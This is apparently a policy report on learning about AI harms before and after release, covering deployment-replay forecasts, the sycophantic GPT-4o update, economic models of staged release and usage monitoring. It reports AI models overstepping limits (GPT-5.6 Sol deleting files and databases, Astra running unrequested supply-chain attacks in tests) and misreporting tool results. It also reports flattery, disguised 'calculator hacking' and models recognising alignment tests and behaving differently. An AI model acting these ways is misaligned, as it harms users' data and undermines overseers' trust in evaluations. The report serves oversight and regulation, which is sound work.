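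Jones and colleagues extrapolated by about a thousandfold at most, but going from 1,000 test messages to a popular chatbot's billion conversations a day means extrapolating a millionfold. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking it would have been too expensive. They also drew the small and large samples from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when a request fails, so a forecast based on past requests may not cover future ones.

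### Replaying old conversations to a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will behave badly and checks the forecast against real use. The researchers take conversations that people had with the current model, remove the last answer from each and have the new model write another. A separate model then grades the new answers for bad behaviour. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

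They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers would typically be about 15 or 7. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers:

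| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

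The first forecast is impressive because OpenAI's method predicted a tripling of the rate almost exactly. The last forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do a calculation while presenting it as a search, which is a fairly harmless deception.

The error on emotional reliance matters more. The forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the real rate was two and a half times higher than before. For a service giving a billion answers a day, the forecast would be too low by about 215,000 answers a day that encouraged unhealthy dependence. One possible reason is that OpenAI replaces only the last answer in a conversation with the old model, so the user never builds up a relationship with the new model over many messages. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

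How useful it is to replay ordinary conversations depends on what the method is compared with. OpenAI normally tests new models on difficult prompts, which are past messages that made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Without this selection, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well as replay. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but did no better on the study's main statistical measure.

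OpenAI also did not make all the forecasts in advance. It registered its first set in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved its simulation and registered a new set on 20 April. Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team had looked at the results by then, which protects against fitting the forecasts to the outcome. After seeing the results, they corrected errors, one of which had made their method look better than it was. The study is good evidence that the method can work, and the company reported its own mistakes, but a regulator should want to see the study repeated.

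The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the method may improve a lot. Rare harms are a harder problem. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure a behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a harm just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times a day.

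OpenAI used the method again for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, but it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. It found no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol in its replay, which is weak reassurance given how badly the earlier version underestimated the same behaviour. A forecast becomes useful evidence once somebody compares it with the result, so regulators could ask developers to file their forecasts before release and the measured rates a month later. This would also give regulators the rates per answer that incident reports lack.

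Outsiders can't easily make such forecasts because laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers, as OpenAI notes on its alignment research blog. When Williams and colleagues instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is surprisingly good for such old data, and would be enough to notice a large change in a common behaviour. But WildChat comes from users of earlier ChatGPT models, so it may work less well for other companies' products, and it is of little use for forecasting the behaviour of agents that act on a user's computer.

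### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. The update did well in offline tests, which don't involve users, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide which evidence to trust, and launched the update.

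OpenAI went ahead with the release despite its testers' concerns because the testers had only an impression to set against favourable measurements. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its results on problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop releases.

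The A/B test was misleading. People often prefer a model that agrees with them, so too much flattery could improve the results OpenAI was relying on. The update had also introduced users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks helped cause the problem. Its A/B tests included the same kind of rating among their measures, so a model trained to please users would naturally do well on them.

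OpenAI saw that something was wrong within two days of the update entering general use. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. The delays in the earlier inequality added up to about five days, and no regulator was involved. None of the incident-reporting laws now in force would clearly have required a report, because excessive flattery does not itself count as a serious incident, though it can lead to one.

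Use exposes some psychological harms more slowly. Users could see the flattery in a single conversation and complain about it, but they would have been much slower to notice a model that gradually made them more dependent.

The case is also only moderate evidence against testing, since a test for sycophancy could probably have caught the problem. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such a test and would let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the numbers looked good. Replaying old conversations might also have helped if the graders had known to look for flattery. The 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked a year later include emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, but not flattery in general.

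### The files that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted

In the GPT-5.6 system card, dated 9 July 2026, OpenAI published numbers that indicated a problem and warned that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended.

The warning came partly from replaying employees' coding sessions. OpenAI forecast that Sol would more often take "severity 3" actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Monitoring of employees' real sessions showed an increase of similar size. In one session, a user let Sol delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a server). Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others and may have lost unsaved work.

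Another test measured whether a model could finish a task without overwriting a user's data. Sol scored 0.83, which OpenAI called "slightly below" GPT-5.5's 0.88. Sol therefore failed 17% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, a rate about two-fifths higher. The test is deliberately difficult, so neither figure is a failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI stressed that misaligned behaviour remained rare in absolute terms and advised people to supervise the model, especially on long tasks.

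The Indian Express' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* quotes three developers who reported losing data. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote on 13 July that the model had deleted his Mac's home directory on 10 July, the day after the system card came out. Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his entire production database, the live data behind his software. Joey Kudish lost some files but had backups.

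By 16 July, OpenAI had investigated what its employee Thibault Sottiaux called "a handful of reports" of deleted files. He said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, full access to their computer without a sandbox, the barrier that keeps an agent away from other files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

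The warning therefore matched the type of harm but not this cause. The system card attributed the misbehaviour to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as permitted. Sottiaux described a technical mistake, which could also happen to a model that never intentionally exceeded its instructions. The database losses may have had other causes. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot of a message from the agent that attributed the cleared tables to "destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and some wipe a database first.

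Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the forecast was right about how often this would happen. The Indian Express cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault, and that it was too early to know how widespread the losses were. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, classes the event as an incident but gives no number of victims, and its summary is AI-generated. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people had used Sol with full access and no sandbox.

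The reports still showed OpenAI which setting was involved, something its tests had not done. Testers can now recreate the error on a disposable computer before every release. The fault evidently remained after a two-week preview for a small group of partners, which began on 26 June according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Perhaps few of the partners used that setting, or the error happened too rarely for them to notice.

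With GPT-4o, OpenAI gave better-looking numbers more weight than the testers' concern. Here the numbers were unfavourable and OpenAI judged the risk acceptable, so more testing would not necessarily have changed its decision. A regulator who reads such a warning before release can ask what rate of destructive actions the company considers too high, and why users can switch off the protections that would limit the damage.

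### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. OpenAI states on its alignment research blog that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model follows its developers' intentions.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable various tests were to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in three ways. A separate copy of the model read complete records and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. Monitoring software searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others would oversee or score the model's work.

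| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model judged it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly. The near-100% figures are less worrying than they look, because they measure whether a copy of the model could identify a test when asked, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. They don't show that the original model was thinking about being tested while it worked. Standard programming and mathematics tests were just as recognisable, yet the model's reasoning in them never mentioned an alignment test.

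The second and third rows are more worrying. In one group of tests, where the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, the reasoning included a mention of being tested 44% of the time. The monitors also rated such thoughts as affecting the model's decisions far more in alignment tests than in real use. If a model behaves well in those tests because it has recognised them, the results will make it look safer than it is. The measurement could also be too low, because a model's written reasoning can be incomplete.

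Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem, since nearly everything in them really happened. Replays are harder to produce for agents, which may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and websites. OpenAI can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to see whether it does damage, so another model makes up the results of its commands. At first, a model that OpenAI had prompted to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original files, records of earlier commands and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

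This applied to GPT-5.4's work inside OpenAI, where the company had the code and the records. In the July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation was mistaken for the real session 42% of the time. An outside evaluator without the code or records would have to rely on artificial tasks, which models recognise most easily.

### Months of use, and uses nobody planned for

Tests before release are short, but OpenAI has tried to lengthen them by having one model play a vulnerable user over many messages while another answers. In these deliberately difficult conversations, 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5.5 and 97.7% for GPT-5.4. Newer models are therefore not always safer, and a test of single answers might have missed this decline.

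A test with simulated users can count harmful messages, but it can't measure their effects on a person over several months, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. Researchers could learn more from a trial that randomly assigned volunteers to different versions of a chatbot and followed them for half a year. The developer would probably have replaced those versions by then, but the trial would still be worth running if it showed which kinds of answer caused harm, because testers could then look for those answers in later models.

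People also start using models in new ways. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Tests based on the earlier uses would have covered such advice too little. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given bad behaviour often varied more from week to week within one model than between successive models. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during that time may explain part of the weekly variation. A rate measured just before release can therefore soon be out of date.

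Replay is hardest to use for new products because there are few records of people using them. When OpenAI introduced its dots, the agents that act without a user's prompt, it had no long record of customers using such an agent. Developers can replay employees' sessions instead, as OpenAI did with Codex, but programmers at an AI company are unlikely to use an agent the way a retired teacher would. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

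### Where tests can substitute for use

Regulators can't wait for a catastrophe to learn from it, so testing has to substitute for experience. Developers can at least make these tests pessimistic by removing the safeguards, giving the model good tools, and letting experts try for weeks to get dangerous help from it. If the experts fail, an amateur using the public version will probably fail too. If they succeed, the company has to rely on safeguards, which red-teamers have to test as hard as they can.

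Caution of this kind can produce false alarms. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones, but admits that they can also get in the way of harmless users. A regulator might accept many false alarms to prevent a harm as serious as an epidemic, but not one as minor as a rude answer.

Even here, regulators can still learn from use, because somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that the red-teamers missed and may report it before anyone misuses it. A regulator that relies mainly on testing to prevent catastrophe therefore has even more reason to want jailbreaks reported quickly.

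Slow social effects are at the opposite extreme. Suppose that companies hire fewer trainees because a model can do their work, and ten years later there are too few experienced staff to check what the models produce. No test of a model could reveal this, since it depends on the decisions of thousands of employers and on which other models they can buy. The harm may not come from a single product. To detect it, officials would have to track hiring, wages and training over years, and compare places or occupations that adopted AI at different speeds.

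Most harms lie between these extremes, and a regulator can rely on tests for some parts of them:

| Type of harm | How well tests substitute for use | What only use reveals | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Fairly well for what a model can do, less well for what people can achieve with it | Whether people can turn the ability into real harm | In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Terra found software flaws but could not complete attacks on well-defended targets |
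| Misuse | Partly, though for catastrophes they have to | New methods of attack, and how many people try | 86% of one set of forecasts by Jones and colleagues were within a factor of ten, but the requests came from the same source as the test |
| Agent error | Fairly well for the type of error, poorly for its cause | Unusual computers, settings and permissions | OpenAI warned of destructive actions by GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the fault that deleted home folders |
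| Psychological harm | Partly for the model's answers, poorly for their effect on people | The effects of months of use | Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 answers per 100,000 encouraging emotional reliance and found 32.1 |
| Economic and social effects | Hardly at all | How people, employers and institutions adapt | None of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked measures such effects |

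## Releasing in stages in order to learn

A developer can offer a model to a small group first, see what goes wrong, and then decide whether to admit more people. If the model has a flaw that testing missed, fewer people are harmed before the developer discovers it. However, everyone else has to wait for the benefits. Economists disagree about whether the wait is worthwhile, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

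### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a powerful but risky technology gradually. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. One of their examples is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that students were learning less.

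Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. Let *μ* be the probability that it will, given that it has not come yet, and *λ* the rate at which it would arrive. Acemoglu and Lensman use Bayes' rule to show how this belief changes over time:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

The minus sign means that each year without a disaster makes one seem a little less likely. A quiet year is more reassuring if a disaster would normally come quickly (a high *λ*). The belief changes slowly when *μ* is close to 0 or 1, because a person who is nearly certain learns very little from one more quiet year.

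In the paper's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20% and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, so *λ* is 0.05. The equation then gives a probability of 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner should adopt a new technology in a sector once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the chance of being unable to switch back. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

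When the potential damage is large, faster progress slows adoption, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay sacrifices little compared with very large future benefits. Faster progress should speed up adoption if the potential damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

These figures describe a whole technology spreading through an economy rather than the launch of one model. They also depend heavily on *λ*. If a disaster took an average of one year to arrive instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after about seven years.

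Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. The ideal remedy is a separate tax for each sector. If that is impractical, a regulator can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that *λ* stays the same however many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for misuses that researchers can demonstrate in a laboratory. But OpenAI recognised the problem with its flattering GPT-4o update only after releasing it, and might have learned nothing by waiting another month without users. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a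 few sectors.

### If only use reveals the danger

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover the harms only by using the technology. This usually favours faster adoption. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the argument, the reason to pause is to learn during the pause, and if nobody can learn anything in that time, only someone who is very worried should want a pause.

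Gans's model has two periods, and in each a planner chooses a level of use from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full use brings a benefit *b* and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. (Here *d* is not the detection delay in the earlier inequality.) The planner starts with a probability *μ* that the technology is harmful, and gives the second period a weight *δ*, slightly less than 1. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the level of use in that period, so a release to everybody is certain to reveal the harm.

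Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology. With full release, the first period is worth *b* − *μd* on average. In the second period, use continues only if the technology has proved harmless, so the total is

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

This is positive if *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*). With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, the limit is about 0.39. If *μ* is 0.3, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so the early loss is worth accepting to find out whether the technology is safe.

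If adoption is irreversible, a planner who discovers the harm can stop further growth, but the existing users are stuck. Let *x* be the level of use in the first period. If the technology is harmful, there is a probability 1 − *x* that nobody finds out and everybody uses it in the second period. There is a probability *x* that somebody does find out and only the original share *x* goes on using it. Expected use of a harmful technology in the second period is therefore 1 − *x* + *x*², and the total value is

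*x*(*b* − *μd*) + *δ*[(1 − *μ*)*b* − *μ*(*d* − *b*)(1 − *x* + *x*²)].

The best partial release is

*x* = ½ + (*b* − *μd*)/(2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)),

unless this exceeds 1, in which case the planner should release to everybody. If even the best release has a negative value, the planner should not release at all. The table gives the best first-period release for the same values of *b*, *d* and *δ*.

| Probability of harm, *μ* | Reversible | Irreversible | No chance to learn |
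|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Everybody | Everybody | Everybody |
| 0.20 | Everybody | 69% | Everybody |
| 0.27 | Everybody | 45% | Nobody |
| 0.30 | Everybody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 0.40 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and pessimists more willing to release. At *μ* = 0.20, a planner who could learn nothing would release the technology to everybody, but one who can learn withholds it from some people in case the news is bad. At *μ* = 0.27, a planner who could learn nothing would release it to nobody, but one who can learn releases it to some people because the news might be good.

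Several formulas in the January 2024 draft do not follow from its payoffs, so the results here are calculated directly from the payoffs. For example, under one printed formula, the planner should choose full reversible release at *μ* = 0.5, even though the expected loss from doing so is 0.55. These errors do not affect the general argument, and Gans draws the same conclusion in the abstract of the version published in 2025.

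In the reversible case, the best choice is always to release to everybody or nobody, because each extra user adds the same amount to the chance of detecting harm. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary by Gans, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That advice fits the irreversible case better, and the commentary warns that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse.

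### When use does not reveal the harm

Gans assumes that a full release always reveals any harm. But Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it, and authorities never learn of many AI harms. Gans does not work through the case in which a full release reveals the harm only with probability *q*, but his payoffs make this easy to do.

At *μ* = 0.3, the first period still loses 0.2. If the planner hears nothing and carries on, there is now a probability of 0.3 × (1 − *q*) that the technology is harmful and remains in use, at a net cost of 3. For a reversible release, the total becomes

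−0.2 + 0.9 × [0.7 − 0.9(1 − *q*)] = −0.38 + 0.81*q*.

Release is worthwhile only if *q*, the share of such harms the planner would discover, is at least about 0.47. Below that, the planner should not release the technology at all, even though it could be withdrawn at any time, because the ability to withdraw a model is of little use if the planner never learns that it is harmful.

The value of *q* depends partly on incident reporting. In the earlier example of a model that its developer replaced after seven weeks, officials received 5% of cases and had about a 10% chance of getting the five reports they needed. With *q* at 0.10, the release loses 0.30 on average. Doubling the reporting rate to 10% would raise *q* to about 0.54, which is enough to make the release worthwhile. If officials acted on three reports instead of five at the original 5% rate, *q* would be about 0.44, just short of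 the minimum. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that better reporting can change whether a company should release a model, as well as how quickly officials respond afterwards.

Slow remedies have a similar effect. If a share *s* of the second period passes before a correction takes effect, the condition becomes *q*(1 − *s*) ≥ 0.47. A regulator that detects 80% of harms would have to correct them within the first 41% of the period.

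An optimistic planner needs reports less. At *μ* = 0.2, a full reversible release is worth 0.38 even if nobody ever detects the harm, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage. Perfect detection would raise its value to 0.92. A company that is confident in its model will therefore want to release it even if reporting is poor, while the public would gain a great deal from better reporting.

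The same arithmetic applies to the choice between release and testing. Suppose the planner at *μ* = 0.3 could keep the technology off the market for the first period and test it instead. Release would be better only if use were about 25 percentage points more likely than the tests to reveal the harm, because the planner has to make up for the damage done while learning. If the tests had a 60% chance of revealing the harm, for example, use would need at least about an 85% chance.

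Gans thinks tests will often fall short when AI interacts with human behaviour. In a school, a chatbot might make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from working, but later give them personalised teaching they could not otherwise get. A short trial might detect the first effect and miss the second. A trial could also miss a later harm, as with a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour once it is widespread.

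Reducing the damage is an alternative to learning about it sooner. If better cybersecurity or support for displaced workers cut *d* from 4 to 3, full release at *μ* = 0.3 would be worthwhile even if *q* were zero. Gans finds that, when adoption is reversible, such protection makes learning by use less valuable because there is less harm left to avoid.

### How many people should go first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to start small even when a release is reversible. They assume that the first few users reveal more than the same number added later. If *n* people try the model, the chance of learning something useful about its risks is

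(*n*/*κ*)^*α*,

where *κ* is the number of users that would make learning certain and *α* is less than 1. With *α* at 0.5, a test on a quarter of *κ* gives a 50% chance, so the remaining three-quarters add only as much as the first quarter.

The best size for the test depends on a ratio, *Λ*. It compares what society can expect to gain later, per person, from acting on the information with the expected net harm of letting one more person use the model now. For a population *N*, the best size is

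*n* = *κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. Suppose that *α* is 0.5, that testing on 10% of the population would make learning certain, and that *Λ* is 0.1. The right test group is then 2.5% of the population. If the developer believes that the ratio is 0.2, it will want to test on 10%, four times as many people.

Developers will tend to set the ratio too high because they do not bear all of the harm and may underestimate it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxing the harm, the usual economic remedy, fails when a regulator can't tell how much harm a developer expects. A tax on actual damage does not deter a company that expects no damage. A tax on expected damage has to be adjusted to each company's beliefs, and companies would misreport those beliefs to pay less.

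They therefore recommend that a regulator limit the size of the first release and use the results to decide whether to approve a full one. When the expected harm is low enough, the regulator should allow full release immediately. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a similar arrangement for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it.

This preprint makes some convenient assumptions. It measures welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so a regulator's excessive fear never counts as a mistake. It also assumes that everyone sees the test results, whereas in practice the company holds the data and may have reasons to withhold it.

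The assumption that a small group of users reveals more than its share of problems holds for common faults. If a chatbot gives bad advice in one conversation in a hundred, the first thousand users will probably expose the problem. The assumption fails for a rare harm that officials recognise only after five reports, because doubling a very small group more than doubles the chance of reaching five. Early users then reveal less than their share.

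If the first release can't be undone, a test has no value in this model, because nobody can act on the result. The regulator should then just allow or forbid the release. But a company that plans to publish an AI model's weights, which is irreversible, can first run a reversible test by hosting the model for a limited group. A regulator could insist on that test.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

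A single test followed by a single decision is a crude way to learn about harms that take time to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by expanding and by waiting, and shows that the two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, some psychological effects of chatbots may appear only after many people have used them for a long time, in which case neither a brief release to millions nor a long trial with a few hundred people would reveal them.

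They propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on scale that the regulator sets in each period using the evidence available by then. The company can expand freely up to the cap. To set it, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it made every decision itself.

For example, a regulator might first cap an AI model at one million users. If a month passes with no serious warning, it raises the cap to ten million. If reports point to a flaw, the cap stays there while officials investigate. In the theoretical model, nobody can reduce the technology's scale, so bad news can only stop it from growing. A regulator of hosted services could also lower the cap.

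Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first is that when a regulator does not know everything the company knows or exactly what it wants, the speed limit gives the best worst-case result of all the rules they consider, including taxes.

The proof starts with a company that knows no more than the regulator. In that case, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, which the cap follows. A company with extra information may choose to stay below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is keener to expand than society is, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. So if the company chooses to stay below the cap, that is better for society too.

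The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep its rule. A company that expects a rule to change may expand or hold back to influence the new one. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule among those with the same worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

These results are strong, but a worst-case guarantee can still be poor, and other policies might do better on average. The regulator must also be able to observe the technology's scale and stop the company from exceeding the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

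It is unclear how to measure the scale of an AI release. A company can count the customers of a hosted chatbot but not the users of an open-weight model. A cap on customers would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because those agents had not been released. For agents, a regulator might have to limit how many run at once or what they may do, and apply the limit to agents used inside the company as well as outside it.

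### The restricted releases of 2026

When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that a company would hold back a model to learn about its risks to society. Guerreiro and colleagues now cite as an example Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. They say Anthropic designed the release to generate information about risks before wider deployment.

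Project Glasswing matches the first half of their proposal, except that the company, not a regulator, decided to restrict access. The second half would require an authority to see the results and approve the next step. The suspension of Fable 5, which Anthropic thought was prompted by a jailbreak, shows why this review matters. Partners with permission to use a powerful model have little reason to look for jailbreaks, so a restricted release may reveal more about what the model can do than about its safeguards.

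OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes access for a limited set of organisations from 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow "over the coming days". OpenAI announced both stages at once. Bad results could still have delayed the wider release, but its timetable did not depend on the first customers meeting any published standard of safety.

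A few days would be enough to notice a fault that affects many conversations, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but not to recognise one that appears once in ten million. Even after the two-week preview of GPT-5.6, the fault that deleted users' home folders remained.

OpenAI also staged Astra by capability. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. This is sensible because the company can learn about everyday faults from millions of people while keeping the most dangerous functions from nearly all of them. But users could find a way past the restriction, and officials would want to hear quickly if anyone did.

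The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not regulate them, examined Astra before its release. It switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and ran the model in simulated networks. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other organisations rely on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

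The institute published these results on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. They came from a test, so they do not show how often Astra misbehaved for its first customers. The American state laws do not require a company to give officials usage data from a restricted release. The European Commission can demand information, but it would have to know what to ask for and ask before the company widened access.

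### Watching use without waiting for reports

A small release produces few incident reports, so developers and regulators need other ways to learn from it. The most direct way is to examine how people use the model. Having employees read conversations would be slow and would expose a lot of private information.

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in a 2024 paper, uses a language model to write a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. The system drops groups with too few users and checks the summaries for private information. An analyst might learn that several thousand people had asked about stopping a medicine, without learning who they were.

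This can reveal patterns that no user would report. In the paper, Anthropic describes finding a network of accounts that used Claude to write spam for manipulating search results. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, but the company could recognise the network once it saw the accounts together.

The privacy protection also limits Clio's use as an early warning. If a new model gives dangerous advice to 20 people in its first week, they may form a group too small for the system to keep. A company can search separately for harms it already has in mind, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. Both methods may miss a new harm that affects only a few people.

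Usage analysis would suit a regulator well during a restricted release. Each week, the company could report the total for each type of problem, the number of conversations and the exact version of the model, without sharing anybody's messages. The regulator would still depend on the company's choice of categories and its honesty, but an outsider with access to the underlying system could check both.

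Embedded evaluators might fill that role. These are outside specialists who work inside an AI company, with continuing access to its models and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Anthropic committed to having them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same, according to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI.

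An evaluator already working inside a company can spot problems earlier than an ordinary auditor. METR and Redwood Research began work only after the Hugging Face breach, but an evaluator inside OpenAI in May could have asked for records of its agents' online activity and might have found the posts on the German wiki weeks before the attack. The evaluator would have needed access to training runs and the freedom to choose what to investigate, because someone who sees only what the company selects is little better placed than an outsider.

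Evaluators whose contracts allow them to speak only to the company may help it correct a flaw, but the regulator won't learn of it any sooner. They need permission to report serious findings directly to an authority, and ideally a legal duty to do so, which companies couldn't remove by contract. Even then, an evaluator who works with the same engineers for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating the evaluators would help, but some of their knowledge of the company's systems would be lost.

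### Choosing the first users

Developers tend to give early access to their own employees, business partners or customers on expensive plans. These people are easy to contact and often good at describing faults, but they differ from later users. Few are likely to be young teenagers, and staff at a security company will not usually ask a model for advice about a divorce. If a model seems safe with this group, the developer has learned little about harms that depend on who is using it.

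A company can avoid much of this problem by choosing the first users at random from its existing customers and leaving the rest on the old model. This also provides a comparison group, which incident reports lack. Both groups have the same usual rate of social withdrawal, so the company could detect the rise from 2.0% to 2.1% that officials missed in the earlier example without knowing the usual rate in advance. With about 160,000 people on the new model and a much larger group on the old one, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

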